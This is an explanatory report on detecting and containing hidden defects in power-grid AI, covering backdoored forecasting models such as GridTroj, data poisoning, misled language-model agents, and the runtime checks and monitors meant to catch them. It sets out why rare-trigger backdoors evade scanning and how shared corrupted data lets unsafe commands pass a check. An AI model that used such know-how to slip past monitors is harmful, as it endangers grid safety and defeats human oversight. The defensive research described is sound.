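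| Bad-data test | Whether meter readings agree with the grid model | A forecast isn't a meter reading |
| Network monitoring | Senders, destinations and formats of messages | The usual server sends the usual file |
| Software health check | Whether programs are running | The model is running |
| Range check | Whether the forecast is plausible for the season | 940 is well within the normal range |

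These checks all work correctly, but only a comparison with actual demand will reveal the error. Errors in live measurements can also go undetected, because a coordinated change to several readings can leave the residual unchanged.

A monitoring system can also fail without anyone noticing. When FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped, the operators' screens looked much as they would have with no new alarms to show. The task force notes that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not. A simple way to do this is to send a test alarm every minute and alert staff if one doesn't arrive. This would catch a program that has stopped, but not a model that keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results.

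Adding alarms doesn't always help, because operators can miss a correct warning among hundreds of others. The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's region, had software that tested what would happen if another line failed. At about 15:00, the software listed several hundred violations, some on FirstEnergy's lines. MISO also received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

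### Why the innocent explanation usually wins

Even when a forecast is visibly wrong, staff have good reasons not to suspect that someone has tampered with the model. Cloud may have arrived earlier than forecast, or a thermometer may have failed. The model may also have drifted, which means it has lost accuracy as real conditions moved away from those in its training data. Drift happens on any grid where customers are adding solar panels, heat pumps or electric cars. All these causes are common, while poisoned or backdoored models are, as far as anyone knows, very rare, so an engineer who assumes an ordinary cause will nearly always be right.

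This makes a small number of harmful errors very hard to notice. Suppose a sound model makes a large error on an average of 20 days a year, and a hidden defect adds two more. If the errors occur independently, the yearly total varies by about √20, or 4.5 days, through chance alone, so a count of 22 would not stand out. Over T years the defect adds 2T bad days, while chance variation grows to about √(20T). The excess reaches twice the chance variation only after 20 years, by which time the utility will probably have replaced the model.

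A defect that added 20 bad days a year would stand out within the first year. Counting errors therefore works reasonably well for catching defects that cause errors often, but poorly for catching a backdoor that its owner triggers once or twice.

Fixing an apparent cause can also hide the real one. If engineers retrain the model because they suspect drift, its average accuracy may improve even though a backdoor survives. If they replace a thermometer and the next forecast is good, they are likely to conclude that the thermometer was at fault, even though the condition that triggered the defect may have ended on its own.

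Coincidence can also make an accident look like an attack. The Blaster computer worm began spreading across the internet three days before the 2003 blackout, and many people suspected it had caused the blackout. GE didn't immediately rule out an indirect role for the worm, even though the energy management system didn't run on Windows and so couldn't have been infected. The Register quotes Unum as saying that in the early stages "nobody really knew what the root cause was".

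### Operators who trust the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over evidence that contradicts it. The 2003 investigation documented, in unusual detail, what looks like this bias in a grid control room. FirstEnergy's operators received phone calls about possible line trips and overloads from AEP, a nuclear plant, the company's own eastern control centre and two regional grid organisations. They discounted these reports based on outdated information from their own systems.

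Paper charts in the control room also showed signs of the failure. While the servers were down, many of the charts that tracked power flows kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it at the time or added it later.

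This was an accident, not an experiment, so it can't show how much automation bias affected the operators' behaviour. They were also inadequately trained, communication was poor, and the people who called them often had incomplete information. Few experiments appear to have tested how grid operators respond to wrong advice from AI. Thapa and colleagues list automation bias as one way people can lose effective control of a system while formally remaining in charge, but their grid example is hypothetical.

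AI advice that is usually good could make the problem worse. Suppose an operator reviews 20 recommendations per shift and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. The operator will see a dangerous one about once in 500 shifts, or every two and a half years at 200 shifts a year. By then, the operator will have accepted thousands of sound recommendations and had almost no practice at rejecting a bad one. Requiring human approval adds little protection if the operator has neither the time nor the independent information to check the advice.

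Operators may also lose the skills they need when automation fails. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI could condition people not to understand the system it depends on. They suggest that high-consequence uses, such as autonomous protection, may need conventional fallbacks and manual operation. The concern is reasonable, but they don't measure any loss of skill among grid operators.

Skill alone might not have been enough in 2003. The task force explains that control rooms have alarms because nobody can watch everything on a power system at once. Without alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have had to scan many displays continuously. At times that afternoon, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds.

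A FirstEnergy operator finally checked because of calls from outside the faulty system. AEP had its own equipment at the far end of a line it shared with FirstEnergy, and its staff called more than once. The operator compared their account with the actual breaker positions only after they reported that the line had tripped and stayed out.

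## Testing data and models for hidden defects

FirstEnergy's operator found the alarm failure by comparing the control room's information with a neighbour's account. Most tests for hidden defects similarly compare data or a model with something independent of it. Component lists and firmware analysis can find known flaws in code, but they reveal little about wrong training data or altered weights. To find those, utilities need other methods, from checking data before training to monitoring models in use.

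### Signed records of where data came from

The earliest check takes place when a utility collects its training data. Software calculates a hash of each file, and the data's owner signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that nobody has changed the file. If everyone who cleans, merges or labels the data also signs the result, the utility has a record of each step from collection to training.

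Suppose a utility signs a hash of each month's archive when the month ends. If an intruder edits January's records in March, the hash no longer matches, and the utility can stop the next retraining run. The calculation takes seconds, but managing the keys takes much more effort. Old meters and RTUs often can't sign data, so the signed record may have to start at the historian instead of the sensor.

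Data can be wrong even when its signature is valid. If a technician entered the wrong transformer ratio in December, January's archive will be wrong but still validly signed. Thapa and colleagues similarly point out that signing and provenance records for models establish where a component came from and whether it has changed, but don't prove that it behaves safely in operation. They also cite evidence that some vendors don't disclose the origins of AI features built into their products. A utility can therefore keep full provenance records for its own data but may get only partial records for a model it buys.

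### Screening training data

Statistical screening scores each record in a training set by how far it is from the others, and lists the most unusual ones. A poorly chosen score can miss a wrong record. Suppose a utility has recorded demand on five similar evenings as 970, 985, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,300 megawatts, and the last figure is wrong. The average is 1,053 and the standard deviation is 139, so the last record is only 1.8 standard deviations from the average and would not be flagged under a common threshold of 3. The wrong record looks less unusual than it is because it raises both the average and the standard deviation.

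Using medians avoids this problem. The median demand is 1,000 megawatts, and the five records differ from it by 30, 15, 0, 10 and 300. The median of those differences is 15, which statisticians multiply by about 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. The result is about 22 megawatts. The last record's difference of 300 is about 13.5 times that, far above the threshold.

The check takes little computing, but engineers have to examine whatever it flags. A severe cold spell also looks unusual, so deleting every flagged record would remove the conditions that matter most for training the model. The check easily misses small errors and scaling mistakes that affect every record. If somebody had changed the 1,000 to 1,030 in a much longer set of similar records, the altered value would have scored only about 1.4.

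Neural-network detectors can learn more complicated patterns, but the results on grid data are mixed. Chen and colleagues tried two detectors on GridTroj, with little success. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.38 out of 1 against the BadTime backdoor, and 0.41 and 0.50 against BackTime. They reached 0.68 and 0.74 only against an older method that poisons a random half of the training samples, which would be the hardest of these attacks to carry out unnoticed.

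### Checking data against physics

Physical checks test whether related readings could all be true at once. The software might test whether the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it plus losses, whether solar output is zero at night, and whether a wind farm's output fits the wind speed. It lists the records that break a rule, and the rule often suggests the cause. If a solar plant seems to produce 5 megawatts shortly before sunrise, its timestamps may be off by an hour. A statistical screen could miss this error because 5 megawatts is an ordinary value for the plant.

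These checks are easy to run, but somebody has to write the rules and keep the grid model up to date. Each rule also needs some tolerance, because readings taken a few seconds apart won't balance exactly and a solar plant with a battery can legitimately export power at midnight.

The main weakness of physical checks is that they can miss false data that obeys the rules, such as GridTroj's forecasts or the poisoned fault data that Bai and colleagues designed. Still, in the doctoral thesis *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026), Sánchez Collado explains that a realistic attack on grid data has to stay physically plausible and follow the equipment's communication protocols. Physical checks therefore limit an attacker's options even when they don't catch the attack. A utility can also apply the same rules to a model's forecasts every day.

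### Scanning a model for backdoors

Testers can look for signs of a backdoor in a trained model. One method, trigger reconstruction, needs a set of clean inputs and usually the model's weights. For each possible output, software searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that output for nearly all inputs. In a model without a backdoor, this change is usually large for every output. Suppose a fault locator chooses among 86 lines. For most lines, the software has to alter about 40 readings to make the model place the fault there, but for line 12 it has to alter only three. Line 12 is then a suspicious output, and the changes to those three readings are a rough copy of the possible trigger.

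The amount of computation grows with the number of possible answers, because each needs its own search. Forecasting models are even harder to test this way, because a forecast of 96 values has no short list of possible answers to work through. Chen and colleagues name continuous outputs as one way forecasting differs from classification. The search can also miss a trigger that changes from one input to the next, or flag an answer that a sound model happens to give easily.

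Another approach examines activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce while it processes an input. Testers run the training set through the model, record the activations in one of the last layers, and group similar ones. If the examples labelled "normal" form two distinct groups, the model may be reaching that answer in two ways, one of which relies on a trigger. Testers need the model's weights and the training data, including the poisoned examples. The method can fail if poisoned examples resemble clean ones, and GridTroj's designers deliberately included poisoned examples whose real outcomes were already close to the false pattern.

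Most of the evidence for these two approaches comes from image classifiers, with some from text. Neither approach appears to have published detection rates on grid data. The nearest results are for forecasting models in general, where three techniques for recognising triggered inputs did about as well as guessing against BackTime. The undetectability theorems also rule out a scanner that works on every model. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a grid model is safe, though a suspicious result is worth investigating.

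### How often an alarm is right

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the defect it looks for is rare. The chance that an alarm is right is

P = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here s is the share of bad cases that the detector catches, f is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all cases that are bad. Suppose s is 99%, f is 1% and b is one in 10,000. A million cases include 100 bad ones, of which the detector catches 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good cases, or 9,999. So 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are right.

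A model that makes a forecast every 15 minutes makes 35,040 a year. At these rates, staff would get about 350 false alarms a year, or nearly one a day, and three or four correct ones. After a few months, they would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns.

Lowering the false-alarm rate, f, helps more than catching the last 1% of bad cases. If f were one in 10,000, about half of the alarms would be right. Adding a second, equally accurate test would have nearly the same effect if the two tests' errors were independent and staff acted only when both raised an alarm. Two statistical detectors trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, so pairing a statistical test with a physical one is better.

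### Proving that outputs stay within limits

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish what a model does on every input in a chosen set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The property to prove has the form

f(x) ∈ F for every x ∈ X

Here f is the model, X is the set of inputs and F is the set of acceptable outputs. For a model that schedules generators, X might contain every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. F would contain the outputs that keep every voltage and line flow within its limits.

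X contains infinitely many inputs, so software can't test them one at a time. It calculates bounds instead. Suppose a town has a generator that always produces 80 megawatts, and one line connects the town to the rest of the grid. If demand is x, the line carries the difference between x and 80, in one direction or the other. A tiny neural network can calculate the flow with two neurons:

a = max(0, x − 80)

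b = max(0, 80 − x)

flow = a + b

The utility wants a proof that the flow stays below the line's limit of 25 megawatts for every demand from 60 to 100. The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step. Since x is between 60 and 100, a and b are each between 0 and 20, so their sum is at most 40. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the flow stays below 25, because it allows a and b to be 20 at the same time, which never happens.

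Splitting the input set solves the problem. For demand from 60 to 80, a is zero and b is at most 20. For demand from 80 to 100, b is zero and a is at most 20. The flow is therefore at most 20 in both halves, which proves the property.

The software can also bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Over the whole range, a is never more than (x − 60)/2 and b is never more than (100 − x)/2. When the software adds these lines, x cancels out and leaves a maximum flow of 20, without any splitting.

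The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines the two ideas. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the verifier calculates linear bounds and, if they are inconclusive, splits the input set and repeats the calculation on the subsets. It can process tens of thousands of subsets at once on a graphics processor. The result is "true", "false" or, if time runs out, "unknown", as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains. An "unknown" result gives the utility no guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the model is unsafe.

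### Why a proof stops at the edge of its input set

In the example, a demand of 110 megawatts gives a flow of 30, which is above the line's limit. The proof is still correct, because it covered only demand from 60 to 100.

The model can also behave completely differently outside the set. Suppose somebody adds a third neuron, c = max(0, x − 100), and changes the output to a + b + 10c. For every demand from 60 to 100, c is zero, so the same proof works. It would work with any number in place of the 10. But at a demand of 105, the model's output is 75 megawatts, when the true flow is 25. Some of a model's weights may affect its output only outside the input set, and a proof doesn't restrict those weights.

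A utility that relies on a proof has to notice when conditions fall outside the set the proof covers, and then stop using the model. This is most likely to happen in a heatwave, a cold spell or a major outage, when a wrong schedule would also do the most harm. A larger set would cover more of these conditions, but it makes the bounds looser and the proof harder.

### The size of grid that verifiers can handle

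Early work gave each neuron an on-off variable and used an optimisation program to find the exact worst case. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) used this method to find the largest violation of generator and line limits that any input in the set could cause. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) applied the same method to grids of 39, 118 and 162 buses with simplified equations. Penalising generator violations during training reduced the worst violation by at least 25%. Exact methods become slow as networks grow, because a network with 300 such neurons has, in principle, 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations.

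The largest grid in more recent work has 793 buses and is modeled with the full AC equations. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the voltage at every bus for the cheapest workable generator schedule. These models were between 6,780 and 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver, and this speed is the main reason to use them. The researchers trained each model once in the usual way and once with an added penalty that grew with the worst violation a quick bound calculation could not rule out.

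They then used α,β-CROWN to find an upper bound on each kind of violation. They had it try to prove that the violation never exceeded a certain value, tried a lower value if it succeeded and a higher one if it failed, and repeated this until the range was narrow or time ran out. The table shows how far voltages went outside their limits, as a percentage of nominal voltage.

| Grid | Usual training: worst of 5,000 tests | Usual training: proved ceiling | With penalty: worst of 5,000 tests | With penalty: proved ceiling |
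|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

The true worst case is somewhere between the test result and the ceiling. A ceiling of 5,300% mostly reflects loose bounds, because Giraud and colleagues stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds. The input set also lets every load vary separately, so it includes unlikely patterns, such as one district at 60% and its neighbour at 100%.

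Training with the penalty greatly lowered the ceilings, but a ceiling of 35% is still far too high when utilities try to keep voltage within about 5% of its nominal value. The strongest result was for line flows on the 57-bus grid, where the ceiling was zero, meaning that no combination of loads in the set overloads a line, based on the model's predicted voltages. The penalty also increased training time on the 793-bus grid from about 20 hours to 28.

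By 2026, verifiers could produce guaranteed bounds for grids of several hundred buses, but could seldom prove that a model always respects the limits. A large transmission operator's grid may have about 10,000 buses. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) verified models designed to follow a grid's connections, but only on a 24-bus system, and calls this a feasibility demonstration.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a power-grid problem in the annual competition for neural network verification tools. The problem's largest network has 680,000 parameters, and its networks take up to 402 inputs. The tools have to check power balance and the limits on lines, generators and voltage. Fewer than half of the participants voted to include the problem in the main track, so it went into an extended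 track.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that engineers write down. They can require a voltage to stay within 5% of nominal, but they can't specify a correct forecast the same way, because nobody knows the right answer for every possible input. Most of GridTroj's harm came from plausible forecasts with expensive errors, so a proof that solar forecasts never exceed a plant's capacity would not have prevented it.

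The proof may also apply to a slightly different grid from the real one, because Giraud and colleagues calculated line flows from the voltages that the model predicted, and these flows didn't quite match the demand. On the 793-bus grid, the model trained with the penalty had better guarantees but was less accurate in this respect. It matched the active power at individual loads to 84.9% on average, compared with 89.5% for the usual model.

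Giraud and colleagues tested another design that avoids the mismatch. The model chooses only generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the voltages and flows, so power always balances. But the solver works by repeatedly correcting an estimate, and the verifier can't carry bounds through that process, so it can check the generator settings but not the resulting line flows. Engineers could easily cap a generator setting that is too high, but they can't directly set line flows or most voltages.

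Verifiers can contain mistakes too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is a particular difficulty because a proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the installed model rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues explain that this alone can make two programs give different answers for an input very close to a limit.

Compressing a model for a small device causes larger rounding errors. Tumlin and colleagues have a method that accounts for errors in the weights when proving how a model behaves. With errors of up to 0.2% in one layer, about what 8-bit storage causes, they verified the model on 69 of 100 images of handwritten digits, compared with 13 for an earlier method. They haven't yet modelled the whole-number arithmetic that many small processors use.

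For networks too large to verify, Tumlin and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee. After 9,230 samples, they can be at least 99.9% confident that a new input from the same source has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in the calculated range. They demonstrated this on a model that detects objects in images. The guarantee would be useful for ordinary errors, but a backdoor that responds to one input in a million could easily fall within the remaining 0.1%.

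### Tests with real equipment

Verification covers only a mathematical description of a model, but the device a utility installs also has its own processor, firmware and timing. Engineers can test the device itself by connecting it to a simulator that calculates the grid's voltages and currents in real time. Amplifiers turn the results into electrical signals, the relay or controller responds as it would in a substation, and the simulator includes that response in its next calculation. Engineers can then see what the device did in each scenario and how quickly.

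These tests can reveal faults that a software simulation leaves out, such as a model that gives the right answer too late. Investigators used a related technique on inverters after the Blue Cut fire. The drawbacks are the price of the laboratory and the time the tests take, because a ten-minute event takes ten minutes to simulate. Testing all 1,035 pairs of failures on the 39-bus grid for just one pattern of demand would take about a week of continuous running. The tests could still miss a hidden defect if no scenario included its trigger.

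Few small utilities could do this themselves, so they would probably have to rely on a manufacturer's tests or share a laboratory.

### Running beside the live system

The next step is to give the model live data without using its output to run the grid. The model receives the same measurements as the existing system and produces forecasts or proposed commands, which software records but doesn't carry out. Engineers compare these with the existing system's decisions and with what later happens on the grid. The test needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even for a model on a supplier's cloud service. The utility has to pay for both systems during the test, which often takes months.

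A model can complete a trial without a serious error and still have a hidden defect. A model that runs every 15 minutes produces 8,640 results in 90 days. If none contains a serious error, then by the 3/N rule the error rate could still be as high as about one in 2,880, or one a month. A 90-day trial that starts in April also doesn't test the model on winter evenings.

Parallel running can't directly show what would happen if a new model controlled the equipment. If a new voltage controller proposes lowering a transformer's tap but the existing system leaves it alone, the next measurements reflect the unchanged tap, so engineers have to simulate the effect of lowering it. They also can't see how the effects of a series of the new controller's actions would have built up over a day. Forecasting models mostly avoid this problem, because a forecast that nobody uses doesn't affect demand.

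### Monitoring for drift

The utility still needs to check whether the model is losing accuracy after it goes into service. It can monitor for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data, which gives an early warning, or by comparing forecasts with outcomes, which measures the loss of accuracy directly.

A running total can detect a small but lasting increase in error sooner than a limit on each day's error. If eₜ is the average error on day t, the total is

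Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

The constant k is slightly above the normal error, so the total stays near zero while the model works well. Suppose the normal error is 20 megawatts, k is 25 and the alarm threshold is 50. Errors of 22, 40, 38, 45 and 39 on successive days give totals of 0, 15, 28, 48 and 62, so the alarm sounds on the fifth day. A limit of 50 on each day's error would not have set off an alarm on any of the five days.

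The same rule is largely insensitive to isolated errors. One day with an error of 60 raises the total from zero to 35, and the total falls by 5 a day once the error returns to 20. This helps when detecting drift, but the rule would also miss a backdoor that someone triggers once, so the utility needs a separate limit for large single errors.

Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes takes very little computation once the outcomes are available. Demand is known within a day, while a prediction that a transformer will fail may take years to check. Monitoring the error also shows only that something has changed, not why. If the utility resets its baseline for normal error every time it retrains the model, a gradual loss of accuracy may go undetected.

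### Explanation tools and their risks

Explanation tools can help engineers investigate such an alarm by estimating how much each input contributed to a particular output. If the average forecast is 1,000 megawatts and tomorrow's is 1,100, the tool might attribute +120 to cold weather and −20 to a public holiday. An engineer might discover that a fault detector depends almost entirely on one meter, which makes it fragile even if it has been accurate so far. CISA and its partners warn that without such insight it can be hard to correct a model's errors or audit it properly.

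These tools explain what a model did but don't show whether it was right, and they can't reveal the influence of a trigger that isn't present. Many produce estimates that vary with the method and settings. Thapa and colleagues add that an explanation is useful in a control room only if it helps an operator decide, under time pressure, whether to trust a recommendation, override it or switch to another system.

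Sánchez Collado shows that explanations can help attackers too. An explanation generally reveals which inputs a model depends on, so an attacker has less to guess. In the laboratory, he attacked several kinds of model, including ones that detect intruders on substation networks and ones that recognise disturbances in power quality. Explanations helped him evade detection, poison training data more efficiently and copy a model.

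The risk depends on who can see the explanations. The EU's AI Act emphasises transparency for high-risk systems, which include energy networks, and Sánchez Collado expects that this may give outside auditors and system integrators access to explanations. He doesn't conclude that utilities should do without them. A sensible response is to protect detailed explanations as carefully as the model's weights. He also tested a defence that spreads a model's reliance over more inputs, which made intrusion detection considerably more robust with only minor drawbacks.

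### What utilities can apply

Most of these methods come from researchers who had the model, the data and plenty of time. Thapa and colleagues compared the conditions researchers assume with those in critical infrastructure. Researchers typically assume repeatable offline experiments, available datasets and clear system boundaries. Operators have old devices, equipment that must keep running, few opportunities for testing, and vendors who restrict access to their models. The comparison draws on published literature, so it doesn't measure how common each obstacle is, but it gives a practical way to sort the methods.

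| Method | What the utility needs | Use on a model it can only query |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Cooperation from everyone who handles the data | Only if the supplier shares its records |
| Statistical screening | The training data | No, except on the model's outputs |
| Physical checks | Related measurements and a current grid model | Yes, on the model's outputs |
| Backdoor scanning | Usually the weights, and clean or training data | Limited |
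| Formal verification | The weights, a precise property and specialist staff | No |
| Tests with real equipment | The device and a laboratory | Yes, if the laboratory can connect to it |
| Parallel running | Live data and months of waiting | Yes |
| Drift monitoring | The model's inputs, outputs and later outcomes | Yes |

A small utility that buys finished products can realistically start with physical checks, parallel running and drift monitoring, which don't require an outage or the supplier's confidential information. They are good at finding frequent or obvious errors but poor at finding a rare trigger. Formal verification makes most sense for a large utility or a manufacturer that has the model's weights and wants to use it to set voltages or generator output, tasks for which engineers can state the limits precisely.

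Buyers can also make the other methods possible by asking for access before they sign a contract. A supplier might refuse to hand over its training data but agree to let an independent laboratory screen the data or run a verifier on the model's weights. The contract should also cover updates, because each result applies only to the version tested. If a supplier changes its model every month, a utility cannot complete a 90-day trial of the version it is using.

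## Limiting what a defective component can do

Even after thorough testing, a utility can't be sure that a model has no rare trigger or that a program will work in the next ice storm. The utility can still limit the harm from a defect by giving each component little authority and checking how the component uses it. It doesn't need to know which component is defective to do this.

### How much authority to grant

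Stewart and colleagues ranked uses of AI by how serious the consequences could be if the AI failed or somebody attacked it. Their criteria included the size and length of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment and cost. They also rated the consequences of not using AI for some tasks.

| Use of AI | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
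| Shared data store and model validation | Moderate | Not rated |
| Fault location | Moderate to high | High (rated for fault detection) |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

A defective maintenance model may cause a crew to service a transformer too early or too late, while a defective autonomous controller could split the grid or reconnect a line at the wrong moment, before anyone could intervene. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident counts, and they warn that a use they rate as moderate could be high at another utility.

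Comparing the two ratings is more useful than looking at either alone. Autonomous control could do the most harm, but going without it has only moderate drawbacks, so most utilities can wait. Manual fault detection, by contrast, may be too slow when a storm damages many lines at once, and a fallen line that nobody notices can start a wildfire. A utility therefore has a good reason to use AI for fault detection, but it can have someone confirm the fault's location before switching equipment.

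The table ranks components by their tasks and does not reflect any other permissions their accounts have. A maintenance model whose account can also change relay settings could do far more harm than its rank suggests.

### Keeping the AI out of the control network

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that OT systems push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the control network. For example, a historian could send new measurements every few minutes through a one-way link to a server outside OT, where a maintenance model reads them. An intruder who took over the model could steal the data or falsify the model's advice, but would have no connection back to a relay or breaker.

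This arrangement suits models that only advise. A model that controls equipment needs some route into OT. For such models, the agencies recommend that a person normally be involved before the AI takes active control. They also advise operators to set bounds for safe operation and decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before they stop using it. Every process that uses AI should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

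The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They note that these models can produce plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, so the advice would cover deciding whether a line is dead and a crew can touch it. The guidance is voluntary.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), published with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, deals with access more generally. Under zero trust, a system doesn't trust a user or device just because it is already inside the network. Defenders assume an intruder has got in and try to limit how far they can go. The same assumption suits latent defects, since a compromised model may also have been inside the network for years.

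Many old substation devices can't check who is sending a command, and an ordinary office security scan may knock them offline, so the agencies recommend putting protection around them. Remote users would connect through one closely monitored computer that requires a second proof of identity, and a hardware device called a data diode can physically limit a link to one-way traffic.

They also recommend dividing the network into zones that can keep working if the connections between them fail, and separating control systems from safety systems. Within a zone, an account might be allowed to read one value in a controller but not change it.

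Utilities can also limit when an account works. If a vendor needs to connect for four hours a month, the utility can open the account only for those hours. A stolen password would then work for about 0.5% of the month. The agencies insist on an exception for emergencies, because a control that locks out an operator during a blackout could do more harm than the intruder it was meant to stop. Emergency accounts should expire quickly, and the utility should keep detailed records of their use.

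Isolation can fail if staff carry malicious software across an air gap on a USB drive or misconfigure a firewall. Cutting off part of a network during an incident can also interrupt a process that depends on it, so the agencies want security staff and operators to work out together which functions could continue, and for how long.

These measures control who can send a command, but they don't check whether the command is sensible. An authorised agent that connects at an approved time through an approved computer can still open the wrong breaker.

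### Checking each command before it takes effect

A runtime check is a separate program that tests each proposed control action against grid limits before the equipment carries it out. Its basic rule is:

applied action = u, if f(x̂, u) is in S; otherwise the fallback

Here u is the action the AI proposes, x̂ is the estimated state of the grid, and f predicts the state after the action. S is the set of states in which every line, voltage and generator stays within its limits. The fallback might be to leave the equipment alone, use conventional automation or ask an operator.

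Suppose two parallel lines supply a town. Each carries 60 megawatts and is rated for 100. An AI agent proposes opening one of them. The town would still use 120 megawatts, all of which would flow through the other line. That exceeds the line's rating, so the check blocks the command.

The check gives the same result whatever led the agent to make the proposal, whether a coding mistake, a backdoor or a misleading document. It can also be much simpler than the AI it checks, which makes it easier to test. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* recommends checking an agent's results the same way as an engineer's, so that correctness depends on the whole system and not only on the language model.

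A check can also correct a command instead of refusing it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a trained controller proposes an action, a safety module simulates it one step ahead, and the software carries out either the original or a corrected version. Simulating one step catches an immediate overload, but it could miss a plan that leaves batteries empty six hours later. A check on limits also can't stop a plan that is safe but expensive, as most of GridTroj's plans were.

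Now suppose faulty meters show only 40 megawatts on each line. The agent proposes the same command, and the check approves it because it predicts that the remaining line will carry 80 megawatts, but the line actually carries 120.

The check worked as its programmers intended, but it used the same wrong readings as the agent. A safety margin wouldn't necessarily help. If the utility lowered the limit from 100 megawatts to 90, the false prediction of 80 would still pass. A limit below 80 would stop it, but would also stop all actions that really would put 80 megawatts on the line, which is a safe load.

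An independent measurement could reveal the error. If customers' meters show that the town is using about 120 megawatts, the check can calculate that the remaining line would have to carry all of it. This works only if the fault or attacker that changed the line readings hasn't also changed the meter readings.

### When the check has the wrong model of the grid

Rafy tested a check called TwinGridShield in August 2026 on a simulated grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines or transformers. The check simulates each command and rejects any that would overload a line, cut off part of the network, exceed a generator's limits or disconnect too much demand. When it rejects a command, it leaves the equipment unchanged, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the case to an operator or a separate controller.

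In 500 simulated attacks, a random command generator stood in for a misled language model and proposed 421 unsafe actions. TwinGridShield released none of them. A filter that looked for suspicious wording in the instructions let 210 through, because it recognised only some kinds of attack.

The perfect score mainly confirms that TwinGridShield follows its own rules, because the software and the test used the same model of the grid to decide which commands were unsafe. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a further experiment, in which the real grid differed from that model, as the main test of robustness.

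| Size of the error | Unsafe commands approved when demand readings were wrong | Unsafe commands approved when true line ratings were lower than recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 5% for demand, 5% for ratings | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| Up to 10% for demand, 10% for ratings | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 20% for demand, 20% for ratings | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less harm because some readings were too high and others too low, so their effects on a line partly cancelled out, while the rating errors all pushed in the same direction. A utility could make a rating error like this by failing to update its records after replacing a line with a smaller one, or by using a winter rating on a hot day.

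The check rejected no safe commands in these tests, so a utility might add a safety margin to its ratings and accept a few false refusals. Accurate records would be better, because they reduce unsafe approvals without causing false refusals.

The check was fast enough on the 14-bus test grid, taking 0.44 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, but a real transmission grid has far more buses and would need more computing. The tests also used a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage, and covered only one action at a time. They would not reveal problems that could arise from a series of commands or from a line failure soon after an approved command.

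### Giving the check independent evidence

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, published in November 2026, Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas tested what happens when a check and an agent use the same corrupted data. Each check had to determine whether the voltage would stay below 105% of its nominal value on the same 123-bus network where Claude agents reviewed requests to export solar power. The test used 1,654 requests, all designed to bring the voltage close to that limit.

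A check that combined a full simulation with the usual bad-data test approved 3% of unsafe requests when the data was genuine, but 95% when false data from the solar plants made the voltage look lower than it was.

The improved check takes voltage readings from customers' smart meters, which reach the utility by a separate route. It then applies a simple rule at each chosen meter:

independent voltage reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

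Suppose the false data puts the voltage at 103.0% of nominal, and the extra solar power would raise it by 1.2 points. The ordinary check predicts 104.2% and approves. If a customer's meter reads 104.1%, the new check predicts 105.3% and refuses.

The full version adds a trial in which the plants first make a quarter or half of the requested change. The check then compares the actual rise in voltage with the prediction. This can expose an error in the utility's network records that a single reading would miss.

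| Check | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests refused with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and bad-data test | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar plants for their readings again | 94% | 3% |
| Comparing four customer meters with the estimated voltages | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculating the result from four customer meters | 3.2% | 21% |
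| The same, with a small trial | 3.1% | 22% |

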